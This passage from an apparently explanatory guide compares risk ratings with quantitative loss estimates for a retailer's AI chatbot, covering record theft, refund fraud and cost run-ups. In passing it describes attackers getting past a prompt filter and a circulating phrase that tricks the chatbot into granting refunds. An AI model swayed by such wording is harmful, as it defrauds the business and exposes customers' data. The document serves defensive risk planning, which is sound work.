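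Quantitative estimates are also easier to check afterwards. Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast of "significant" harm is hard to refute, whereas unchanged damage would be clear evidence against a forecast of a tenfold rise. The retailer could check its refund estimate within a year, since 240 frauds would look very different from six in an audit.

Estimates for rare, expensive losses take much longer to check than estimates for frequent, cheap ones, though the retailer needs them more. If the yearly chance of a record theft is 40 per cent, a year without one has a probability of 60 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, that probability is 90 per cent. One year without a theft therefore favours the lower estimate by only 1.5 to 1. Five such years favour it by about 7.6 to 1, provided the retailer would have noticed a theft, but by then the retailer will probably have changed the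 model and the tools several times.

### Where numbers mislead

The calculator gives 802,526 euros for record theft. Reporting this exact figure would suggest that the finance team knows the risk to the nearest euro, when other reasonable loss estimates give 56,000 or 3.2 million. Rounding helps a little, but giving the range helps more, because someone who sees only "800,000 euros" may trust it more than "High", even though both are based on the same guesses.

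Attackers can also make an estimate out of date. The filter saves 611,000 euros only if the success rate stays at 1 per cent. If attackers learn to get past it, as happened with most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the rate could return to 5 per cent, eliminating the saving. The spreadsheet would still show the old figure until someone repeated the test.

Inputs can also rise together. Suppose a wording that always gets a refund spreads online, so the success rate rises to 100 per cent and ten times as many people try it. Refund fraud would then cost 600,000 euros a year instead of 12,000. A simulation that draws attempts and success rates separately will seldom pair the two extremes, even though one causes the other here. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

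Quantitative estimates are also weak on extreme losses. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, warns that Monte Carlo simulations tend to understate risks with low probability and high consequences. If a disaster has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, a simulation of 1,000 years has about a 61 per cent chance of never including it. Simulating more years fixes this, but not if the expert's range left the disaster out. SaferAI's researchers recommend modelling such losses separately, because their own ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate the total when rare disasters make up much of it.

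The data behind the inputs are often limited. In their report on cyber misuse, Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, and that figures more than a year old may no longer apply.

A company can reduce some risks without estimating their probability. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects such strategies, including making a system stronger than it needs to be, ensuring that it fails safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage can't spread. The limit on look-ups is an example of the last strategy, because it protects the other customers' records whether three people attack in a year or thirty.

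The best way to compare ratings with quantitative estimates would be to record both in advance and see which better predicted later losses. Murray and colleagues say that the shortage of data on actual harm from AI makes quantitative models hard to validate. Risk matrices have no clear advantage here, because Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. The choice between the two methods therefore depends mostly on how clearly each shows its assumptions and how much work it takes.

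### Which scenarios to quantify

SaferAI's quantitative method requires up to a month of part-time work from each expert on a single risk model. The finance team's table might take an afternoon, but even that is too long to spend on every row of a long register. A sensible rule is to rate every scenario in words first, then quantify only the few where the size of the loss could change a decision.

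The analyst can check whether a scenario is worth quantifying by taking its lowest and highest plausible losses and asking whether the retailer would act differently. If it would do the same thing in both cases, an estimate adds little.

| Scenario | Decision | Worth quantifying? |
|---|---|---|
| Record theft | Whether to buy the filter, and how much insurance to take out | Yes, because both depend on the size of the loss |
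| Cost run-up | Whether to set a daily spending cap | Only if the cap could switch off the chatbot during a busy sale |
| Refund fraud | Whether to apply the 50-euro limit per customer | No, if an engineer can make the change in a day |
| Mistaken refund | Whether to check the chatbot's instructions against the returns policy | No, because the check is cheap |

The answers can change with the cost of prevention. If the retailer could stop refund fraud only by hiring two people to review claims, the difference between 300 and 12,000 euros still wouldn't matter, since both are far less than two salaries. The possibility of losing 600,000 euros in a year would matter, and the retailer should then estimate how likely that is.

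For the scenarios it quantifies, the retailer should record the range beside the original rating in the register, with the date and the source of each input. Harm to customers should stay on a separate line. With look-ups limited, record theft has an expected cost of only 5,000 euros a year, but that figure excludes the danger to a customer whose address leaks.
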